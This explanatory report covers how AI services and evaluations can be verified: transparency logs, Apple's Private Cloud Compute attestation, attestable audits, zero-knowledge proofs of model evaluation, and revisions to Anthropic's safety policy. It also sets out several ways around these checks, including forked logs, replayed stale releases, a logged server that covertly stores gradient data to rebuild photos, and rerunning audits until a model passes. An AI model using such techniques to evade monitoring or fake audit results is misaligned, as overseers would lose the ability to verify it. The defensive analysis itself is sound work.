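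A phone can't download a whole log for every request, and to check a hash chain it would have to go through every entry. Transparency logs use a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. The operator then signs the root. Here is an invented log of four releases, with hashes cut to four characters:

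| Hash | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Release 1 | 3f9a |
| Entry 2 | Release 2 | 81c0 |
| Entry 3 | Release 3 | d27e |
| Entry 4 | Release 4 | 06b5 |
| Pair 1–2 | 3f9a and 81c0 | 5be1 |
| Pair 3–4 | d27e and 06b5 | a94d |
| Root | 5be1 and a94d | c713 |

If a server attests to release 3, the phone can compute the hash d27e itself. It also receives an inclusion proof, here the two hashes 06b5 and 5be1. It hashes d27e with 06b5 to get a94d, then 5be1 with a94d to get c713, the signed root. Nobody could find hashes that lead from unlisted software to the same root.

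Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold. The proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about 640 bytes, while the full list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. When the invented log had only three releases, its root was e840. A researcher who saved that root can now ask the operator for a proof and receive the three hashes 5be1, d27e and 06b5. The first two give the old root, e840, and all three give the new root, c713. If the operator had replaced release 2 in the meantime, the hash for pair 1–2 would have changed, and no single value in its place could produce both roots. For a million entries, this proof also needs only about 20 hashes.

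### Two versions of the same log

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in a log, but not that everyone else has the same log. An operator could keep a public log of releases 1 to 4 and a secret one that replaces release 4 with a program that copies users' requests. The operator would sign both roots, then send the secret root to one person's phone with a valid inclusion proof for the copying program. Researchers examining the public log would find nothing wrong.

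The operator could never merge the two logs, because no consistency proof connects the secret root to a later public one. The operator would have to serve that phone from the secret log permanently. IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), a draft for similar logs of messaging keys, describes such a "forked view" as permanent and easy to detect if users compare through another channel what they have received.

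Few people will compare roots by hand, but independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness is an organisation that stores the last root it saw and adds its signature to a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof. Devices then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the operator to get two conflicting roots signed. If a device needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. With five witnesses and four signatures required, the operator would need at least three witnesses to sign both roots. If the device required only two signatures, the operator could take each root to a different pair, and all four witnesses could follow the rules without noticing the fork.

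Apple's 2024 list of transparency commitments doesn't include outside witnesses, but other parts of PCC make it harder to show a forked view to one particular person. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, and carry a credential that doesn't identify the user. These protections help only if the phone also fetches its log data anonymously. If Apple instead showed the secret log to every phone, a researcher could expose it by comparing the public log with the PCC records that users can view on their own devices.

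The web's certificate logs have a weaker check at this step. A log operator first signs a promise to include a certificate, and Apple's rules for these logs allow up to 24 hours to fulfil it. Sachde, a blogger, notes that browsers do not confirm that every promised certificate has entered the log. Browsers require promises from two logs, which protects users unless both operators fail or collude.

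Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, also relies on a log of server software. According to sysdesign-wiki, an unofficial engineering reference, a third party operates the log. If so, Meta could not show a false log without that operator's help, but users would still depend on one organisation to give everyone the same log.

### Genuine releases that are out of date

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the software that prepares a PCC server at startup. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, used Apple's research tools to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's operating data to another machine. Amir (2026) reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

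When Apple fixes a flaw like this, the flawed release stays in the log, because nobody can remove an entry. Its signature and inclusion proof remain valid. If an intruder put a server back on that release, a device that checked only for inclusion would accept the server based on a stale record.

Designers of software updaters have studied this problem for years. The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Cappos and colleagues developed from research published in 2010, defends against two forms of it, both of which use genuine, correctly signed files. In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a computer an older version of the software than the one it has. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same version so that the computer doesn't detect newer ones.

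TUF prevents rollback by putting a version number in each signed file. The computer rejects any file with a lower number than the last one it accepted. In a freeze attack the number never falls, so TUF also gives the files expiry dates. One small file, the timestamp, may be valid for only a day, and the publisher's server keeps renewing it. The timestamp identifies the current snapshot, a signed list of the version numbers of the files that describe the available software. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining an old file from one part of the collection with new files from another.

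Suppose a computer has version 8 of a program, and the publisher releases version 9 on Tuesday to fix an urgent flaw. An attacker who controls the network offers version 7, and the computer refuses it. The attacker then hides version 9 by resending Monday's files. If Monday's timestamp lasts 24 hours, the computer will reject it by the end of Tuesday and can warn its owner. With a 30-day timestamp, the attacker could hide version 9 for most of a month. A new computer has no earlier version number to compare, so at first only expiry dates protect it, and those work only if its clock is right.

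The equivalent for a server log is an expiry date on each entry, or a minimum version that the device enforces. Apple can also stop approving an old release for its servers. That would keep out an intruder, but it would not restrain Apple itself. An expiry date could have exposed the invented bank's stale test report.

### Trust in the hardware

Each server signs its attestations with a key held inside it, so anyone who extracted that key could sign a false statement about what software the server was running. To guard against this, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's key only after these steps. It has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process. The examination covers how Apple prepares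 the servers, but not what their software does with a request.

Even with these checks, Apple designs the chips in its own servers, certifies their keys, signs their software and runs the log. It also writes the software that the phone uses to check the server.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres. The new servers use Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A root of trust is a key or chip that the rest of the check relies on without verifying, so a forger would have to defeat all of them. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in PCC, so the custody record covers the machines as well as the software.

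*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the arrangement also adds suppliers whose mistakes could matter. Apple said the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the rollout as a preview, with Apple's own servers running in parallel. A request that reached Google's servers during those months may have had less protection than Apple's general description of PCC implied.

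Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built the new platform together to meet strict security and confidentiality requirements. Google's work for Apple is not evidence that Google publishes a comparable log for its own private AI service, Private AI Compute.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple lets outsiders inspect PCC more than most cloud companies let them inspect their services. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that the company released a detailed security guide and a virtual research lab that lets researchers run PCC software on a Mac. Apple promised to publish the binaries (the machine code the servers run) for every release, but only part of the source code.

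Dittmar and colleagues found that outsiders can't reproduce Apple's builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file as the developer. They can then check that the source code matches the hash in the log. Without a reproducible build, researchers have to work from the binaries, and Apple's binaries lack the labels that would make them easier to follow.

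A device sends two tokens with each request, a long-lived one that shows it may use PCC and a one-time token for that request. Apple's published source code includes a check of the long-lived token's signature, but when the team overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still processed the request. Somebody who had read only the source code would have believed that PCC was checking the signature. The server also accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. Neither fault revealed the contents of anyone's request, and a device still needed a valid one-time token to get an answer.

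Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is switched off, so a setting may explain the difference. The contents page that ConductAtlas captured lists properties that Apple can change while a server is running. The same code can behave differently with different settings, as with the blanks in Grok's prompt templates, so an auditor needs to know which settings the attestation covers.

The contents page also shows how much PCC has changed since Apple described it in 2024. The service now generates images, analyses home security video and runs a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps some information between requests. In 2024 Apple promised that a server would retain no user data in any form after returning its response. The agent is compatible with that promise if it discards everything when the conversation ends, but a reader who had only the 2024 account would not know to ask whether it does.

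### Logged software that keeps a copy

Attestation identifies a program without proving that it behaves well. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this point in 2004, and Husain and Nguyen have demonstrated it with photographs. They studied Apple Reference Image, which Apple announced in September 2026 as a way to prove that a picture came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server, which has to decrypt the image to develop it and then returns a signed JPEG.

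Husain and Nguyen did not have access to Apple's servers, so they built two small ones with a simplified attestation system and log. Both servers resized a photograph and sent it back, but the second also secretly stored information from it. The researchers put both programs in the log. For each of 27 photographs, the client accepted both servers and received byte-for-byte identical files from them. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the check was working.

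The second server kept part of a gradient, the list of figures that a training step uses to adjust a model. A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias. For a single photograph, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by the input, so

input = (gradient for the weight) / (gradient for the bias).

If the figures are 0.009 for one weight and 0.02 for the bias, the corresponding pixel value was 0.009 ÷ 0.02, or 0.45. From about 48 kilobytes of these figures per photograph, the researchers recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version almost exactly. In a separate timing test, computing and storing the figures took 3 to 57 milliseconds longer than ordinary processing. The method also works on full-size photographs but needs far more storage, about 1.5 gigabytes for a 94-megabyte photograph.

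Husain and Nguyen make clear that none of this is evidence that Apple keeps users' pictures. They also approved the second program themselves, with no outside inspector to object. In the real PCC, a researcher might find the code that stored the data. The data would also become unreadable when the server restarted, because the server discards its disk encryption keys. The program would need an outgoing channel to send the data out before then, and Apple allows only specified logs and metrics to leave. But Selmanaj's discovery shows that the controls on that channel can fail.

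If a researcher found hidden copying in a release, the log would not undo the copying, but it would be strong evidence against Apple, which could not remove the entry or pass off a clean version as the original. Husain and Nguyen recommend disabling permanent storage and outgoing connections unless a task needs them, and having independent reviewers check the program's permissions. Reviewers could confirm those restrictions more easily than rule out every hidden use of a picture, especially when some of the program's behaviour comes from a model's parameters, which nobody can read like ordinary code.

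## Attestable Audits: tying a test result to the model tested

Apple's log lets a phone check which software a server has loaded, but it contains no test results. When a developer publishes a safety score, readers usually can't tell how the developer got it. The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did for some of o1's results, used easier questions, or scored unclear answers generously. Anyone can repeat the test on a model they can download, but a test through an API may reach a different model from the one the developer tested.

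### Signing a model's files

To tie a score to a model, a developer first has to identify the model exactly. A model is stored as a folder of files. Its parameters, also called weights, may fill dozens of them, and the others include a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Changing any of these files can change the model's answers.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's signature format, which covers the whole folder. The developer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user's software then checks the files against the signed manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that hashing each file separately lets a computer process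 many files at once. It also lets users check only the files they need, which helps when a website offers the same model in several formats.

A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose it is. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, a set of signing tools that links each signature to an account and records it in a public transparency log. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models on its *Signature verification* page to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. The page lists the verification software as version 1.0.1, but the command it gives installs version 1.1.1. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its catalogue.

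CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could change the files in between. A developer can also sign a claim about the model, such as its score on a benchmark, but the signature doesn't make the score true. API customers never receive the model's files, so they can't check them.

### From the audit to a user's question

A design from the University of Cambridge uses a TEE to link the score to the files, and the files to the answers that users get. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, start from a conflict of interest. The model's provider doesn't want to give the auditor its parameters, and the auditor doesn't want to give the provider the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. Both can send their files to a TEE that keeps them secret from the other party. The design works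 as follows:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the provider first has a TEE make a smaller, quantised version. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions, so that others can check which original the smaller one came from.
2. The auditor agrees the test code and data with the regulator. A new TEE starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. After checking this attestation, the provider and the auditor encrypt their files so that only this TEE can read them.
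3. The TEE hashes the model and the test, and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the hashes. It then publishes a single overall result in a transparency log, with an attestation, and shuts down.
4. To serve users, another TEE downloads the attestations from the log. The provider loads its model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash is not the one in the log.
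5. A user sends this TEE an encrypted question. The reply comes with an attestation that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result.

The user's software can therefore check a single reply from a closed model, which no statistical test for swapped models can do. The user can also keep the attestation and take it to the regulator if the reply reveals a fault that the audit missed. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the system after a crash to prove in court that the car was running the model that had passed the audit.

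In the published pseudocode, the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the test, then publishes the result separately, although according to the paper the attestation binds the result to both. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, whoever relayed the TEE's output could change the score without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the signed data should include the score.

### What the prototype cost

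Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful replies. They ran the same tests without the TEE, and on a GPU with the 16-bit version of the model:

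| | TEE, 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no TEE | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Inference in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the ordinary CPU's cost to the GPU's. At these rates, a test that generated 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take one machine 63 days in the TEE, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU.

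The last column also shows how much the audited version can differ from the original. The MMLU gap is 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The toxicity rates are close, but they come from only 12 and 13 toxic replies, and the true rates could differ by about two points in either direction.

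The design lets a provider audit the quantised model and serve users the full one. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the quantised model a valid approximation. The attestation proves that the quantised model came from the full one, but someone still has to show that the audit score also holds for the full model, as with scores from o1's near-final checkpoint.

### Faster audits on GPUs

Newer hardware removes most of the delay. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel processor's TEE with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can attest to its own configuration. They could run Llama-3.1-8B without quantising it. Their "proof of evaluation" is a signed record of the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score, along with the GPU's attestation. On the same secure hardware, an MMLU test took 7.93 minutes with the hashing and 7.73 minutes without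 it. They did not measure the slowdown from the secure hardware itself.

Large test sets may not fit in the TEE's protected memory, so the software has to read them from an ordinary disk during the test. The machine's operator could change a question on the disk after the TEE had hashed it. To guard against this, the software hashes each question together with its position in the list as it reads it, then multiplies all the hashes together modulo a large prime. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the software reads the questions, but it changes if someone alters a question or moves it in the list. The hashing added about a minute to the MMLU test.

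Hashing the 15-gigabyte Llama model took about 27 seconds. That tripled the time needed to answer and attest a single prompt, but added only 13% to a session of 50 prompts. A commercial service would do better to hash the model once, when it loads.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. The model has to fit on one GPU, and the prototype's GPU had 94 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that holds at most 47 billion parameters, with no memory left for the calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing secure GPUs do not support splitting work across several GPUs, although NVIDIA has suggested adding this in its next generation.

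### Proofs that need no trusted chip

All these designs rely on the hardware's maker, and attacks on TEE hardware have weakened trust in attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs so that users can choose which to trust. But each additional TEE is another place where the model's parameters or the test questions could leak.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. It shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing some of the inputs, here the model's parameters. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, convert a model's calculations into equations. The provider then proves that it has parameters that match a particular hash and satisfy every equation. This establishes that a model with that hash gave the reported answers to the test questions.

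The reader still learns the model's general design and, in the simplest version, every answer it gave. A further proof can reveal only the score, which keeps competitors from training a copy on those answers. But hiding the answers also keeps outsiders from finding problems that a good average can hide. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition that works much better for white men than for other people.

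Later, a user can challenge the provider to prove that the model with the same hash produced a particular reply. The provider can send replies at once and prove them afterwards, but each proof covers only the challenged reply.

In 2024 the method was practical only for tiny models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one run | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier (MLP) | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
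| Small image classifier (CNN) | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, which is why nanoGPT took 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many parameters. A language model also needs a new run for each token, so a 20-token answer from nanoGPT would take about 15 hours to prove unless several computers shared the work. Each computer would need to load a 219-gigabyte proving key.

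Within one family of models, proving time rises roughly in line with model size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports average proving times of 104, 222 and 526 seconds for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 16 tokens of text. The large version has about six times as many parameters as the small one and took five times as long.

Proving time for a model of a given size has fallen sharply. *Sable* (November 2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter and token. An older system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a faster GPU, but it doesn't hide the parameters. FlashProve, which does hide them, took 0.56 picoseconds.

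At FlashProve's rate, proving 500,000 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 37 minutes, compared with 34 hours at zkLLM's. This is a rough estimate, since FlashProve's figure comes from a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it is close, a provider could now prove the result of a modest benchmark within a few hours.

That weakens Imamura's (2026) argument that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for audits, though the argument still has force for audits that build or run large amounts of other software. Imamura's paper, *Attestable Audit*, is a separate proposal despite its similar title, and its TEE prototype scans Python code, not language models.

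Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. A user can check the proof in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. But the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and discloses some of the model's parameters.

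### Weak tests and unpublished runs

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The scoring rule alone can change a result considerably. The quantised Llama in the Cambridge prototype scored 51.4% on MMLU when unreadable answers were counted as wrong and 57.4% when they were left out. A TEE could attest to either figure. A reader would need the scoring code to know which rule applied, but Attestable Audits lets the auditor share the code with the regulator alone. The auditor could publish the code and keep only the questions secret, but the TEE would then have to hash the two separately, and the published protocol hashes them together.

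A provider can also run an audit many times and publish only the best result. Imamura notes that an attested result means only that this audit produced these results, not that "no audit ever failed", and advises customers to specify the test configuration they require. That stops a provider from choosing an easy test, but it can still repeat the required one until the model passes by chance. Suppose a model gives toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts, and a customer accepts at most 8 in 500, or 1.6%. The model would pass about 15% of the time. If the provider ran the test ten times with different random draws, the model would have an 81% chance of passing at least once, and the attestation for that pass would be genuine.

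In Attestable Audits the TEE publishes the result itself, which helps, but the machine's operator could block its connection or switch it off before a bad result was published. The paper does not try to defend against this. It would be better if the TEE could not start until the public log had issued a numbered entry for the run, containing the hashes and a random seed chosen by the auditor. Every entry would later need a result or an explanation, much like Yamakawa's rule that each attempt must have an outcome.

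The log would have to count runs by provider and product. If it allowed one run per model hash, a provider could get another run by changing a single unimportant parameter, which would produce a new hash. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because the provider can't rehearse the same test on its own machines.

### Changes after the audit

Even a fair result can go stale while the model's hash stays the same. The prototype's toxicity test used a low temperature of 0.3 and began with the instruction “You are a helpful assistant”. A company could later replace that instruction with one that discourages refusals. This would not change the model's hash, just as xAI's edits to Grok's prompt would not have changed Grok's.

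The attestation can also cover the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a published policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A user could then detect a change to the system prompt, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the old score still held.

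Sometimes an audit has to be repeated even though the model hasn't changed. Imamura explains that if a chip maker revokes a flawed version of its TEE, attestations from that version no longer pass verification, and the audit has to run again on updated hardware. The provider and the auditor therefore need to keep the exact model and test files for as long as anyone relies on the result.

Tools are harder to cover than prompts because a search engine or customer database can return different content later without any change to the files that the TEE hashed. An auditor could save and hash everything the tools returned during the test, but this would only show what the model received then, not what it will receive in use.

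## Changing versions of company safety policies

To judge whether a developer should have released a model, a reviewer needs both the test results for that model and the rules the developer had set for itself, which the developer can rewrite. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy and found that it had finished one round of model tests three days late. The policy called for tests every three months. The version that took effect on 15 October 2024 extended the interval to six months, so anyone who checks the late tests against that version will find no breach.

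An outsider checking whether a company kept a promise needs the policy text that was in force on the day in question and evidence of when that text took effect.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company has issued nine versions and published redlines (copies with the changes marked) for some of them.

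| Version | In force from | Main changes | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive rules on tests and safeguards | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds for weapons development and AI research | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider left out of a security standard | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No |
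| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded threshold for automated AI research | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say over outside reviews for the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; full risk reports no longer go to all regular-clearance staff | Yes |

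Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy went through five editions in 134 days. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Redlines are available for the smaller edits but not for the two biggest revisions, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read because nearly every line would be marked. A list of the old commitments and what happened to each would be more useful.

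### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of safeguards meant to stop people from stealing a model's parameters. Before 14 May 2025, the only attackers the company's safety policy explicitly excluded from the standard's scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

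Anthropic announced this change on its policy page as a "minor revision" to a footnote and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the weapons threat that concerned it involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

The reasoning is plausible for that threat, but the edit changed what Anthropic claimed when it said it met the standard. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for some models the same month. A reviewer using version 2.1 would have asked how the company would stop a skilled employee acting alone, a question that was out of scope under version 2.2.

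### The pause commitment of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay remains in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

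- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. It will then delay as needed until it matches them.

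If one careless rival is level with Anthropic, neither promise applies, and the company can decide as it likes.

The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already lists the appendix on competitors, and the changelog records no later change to these two promises. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. But both promises depend on the definition of the research threshold, which Anthropic changed in April and again in July.

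AI tools could dramatically speed up progress while the overall pace stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic said in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost would still cross it. A reader who compared only the old and new versions of the appendix would miss this change to when the promises apply.

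As it had with version 2.0, Anthropic announced the rewrite in a blog post. Anthropic (2026) explains at length why the company restructured the policy, but never uses the word "pause". The entry on the policy page mentions two new kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but does not mention that a commitment was dropped. The changelog refers readers to the blog post. Anthropic describes the change most clearly in the introduction to the current policy, where it says the earlier version promised acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

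### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards for more powerful models might also be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model parameters "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

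In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the roadmaps and risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

The rewrite also made the promise harder to check. Under version 2.2, an auditor could find out from Anthropic's own files whether a required safeguard was in place on the day a model went on sale. The new promises depend on what Anthropic believed at the time about its competitors' unreleased models. An outsider could hardly ever establish that unless Anthropic had recorded its assessment and the evidence for it on the day. The old promise was less firm than it looked, though, because Anthropic had left most of the higher safety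 levels undefined and decided for itself which risks were acceptable.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the chief executive, Amodei (2026), has a section on Anthropic's "voluntary actions". Anthropic had not issued a new version of the RSP by 2 December, so unless one of the two situations in the appendix applies, it could end the pause at any time without breaking its policy.

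### Reconstructing an old version

A company's changelog is the natural place to start, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic keeps one on its policy page and another inside the policy document, and they differ. On the page, Anthropic describes version 3.1 as "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the document, it lists three changes, including one to how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and acknowledges that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

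The difference between the document and the page matters more for version 2.1. According to the document, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The page mentions only Anthropic's new, more general commitment to reconsider its thresholds.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks less often. OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025 with a version that includes a change log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025 and described the main changes in a blog post each time. For all three companies, the only safe way to identify changes is to compare the full texts.

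Checking how a safety policy has changed requires the old versions. Anthropic currently hosts all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but its rules only require it to keep the current one on its website. It makes a stronger commitment for its roadmaps, promising to keep past ones available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former goals. One goal, dated 19 February 2026, was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic records that it met this goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Readers can compare the reported result with the original goal, but they have to trust Anthropic's copy of that goal. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the RSP, which gives readers another list to compare.

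An archived copy held by someone else means readers don't have to trust the company's own record of its past policies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for example, requests a web page as an ordinary visitor would and stores the reply with the time. If the archive is working properly, the copy shows that the company's server sent that text at that moment, but not when the text first appeared or whether staff were following it.

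Two copies of a policy page can narrow down when the policy changed. Anthropic's page once read "Last updated May 26, 2026" and listed version 3.3 as the newest, and the 2 December page lists version 3.4. From those two copies alone, an outsider could tell only that version 3.4 appeared sometime in those six months. Anthropic gives the date as 8 July. An archived copy from 7 July without version 3.4 and one from 9 July with it would confirm that date to within two days.

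Archived copies of web pages can have technical faults. An archive may save a page but not its linked PDF, which in Anthropic's case is the policy itself. It may also combine parts of a page from different days. A website can show different visitors different pages. A missing copy proves little, because the archive may not have visited that day or may have removed the copy at the site owner's request. US courts often admit Wayback Machine captures when someone at the archive certifies how it made them, but the other side can still dispute what the page meant.

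For an important policy, an outsider should save both the web page and the PDF, hash them and get a trusted timestamp. Anthropic's PDF files have names of 40 hexadecimal characters, the length of a SHA-1 hash. If the names are hashes of the contents, anyone can check a saved copy against an old link, even after the file has moved. A Git history, like the one for Grok's prompts, would make the order of versions easier to follow, but confirming the dates would still require copies held outside the company.

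Watchdog groups save readers much of the work of tracking policy changes. ConductAtlas stores dated and hashed copies of company pages, and the Midas Project compares companies' conduct with their published commitments. Their copies are usually better evidence than their conclusions, because two careful readers can interpret the same sentence differently.

### California's 30 days and New York's final text

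Since 1 January 2026, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required the largest developers in California to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must also comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

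The act does not define "material". It also does not require the company to mark the changes or keep the old version online, so the public may get a justification without the text needed to judge it. A company that redacts a published framework must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover old versions as such.

The framework on a company's website can also be a stale record during the 30 days allowed for publishing a change. If a company relaxes a rule on 1 March, releases a model under the new rule on 10 March and publishes the change on 31 March, the release appears to break the published framework until 31 March. Anthropic's rule for its RSP is stricter and requires it to publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect.

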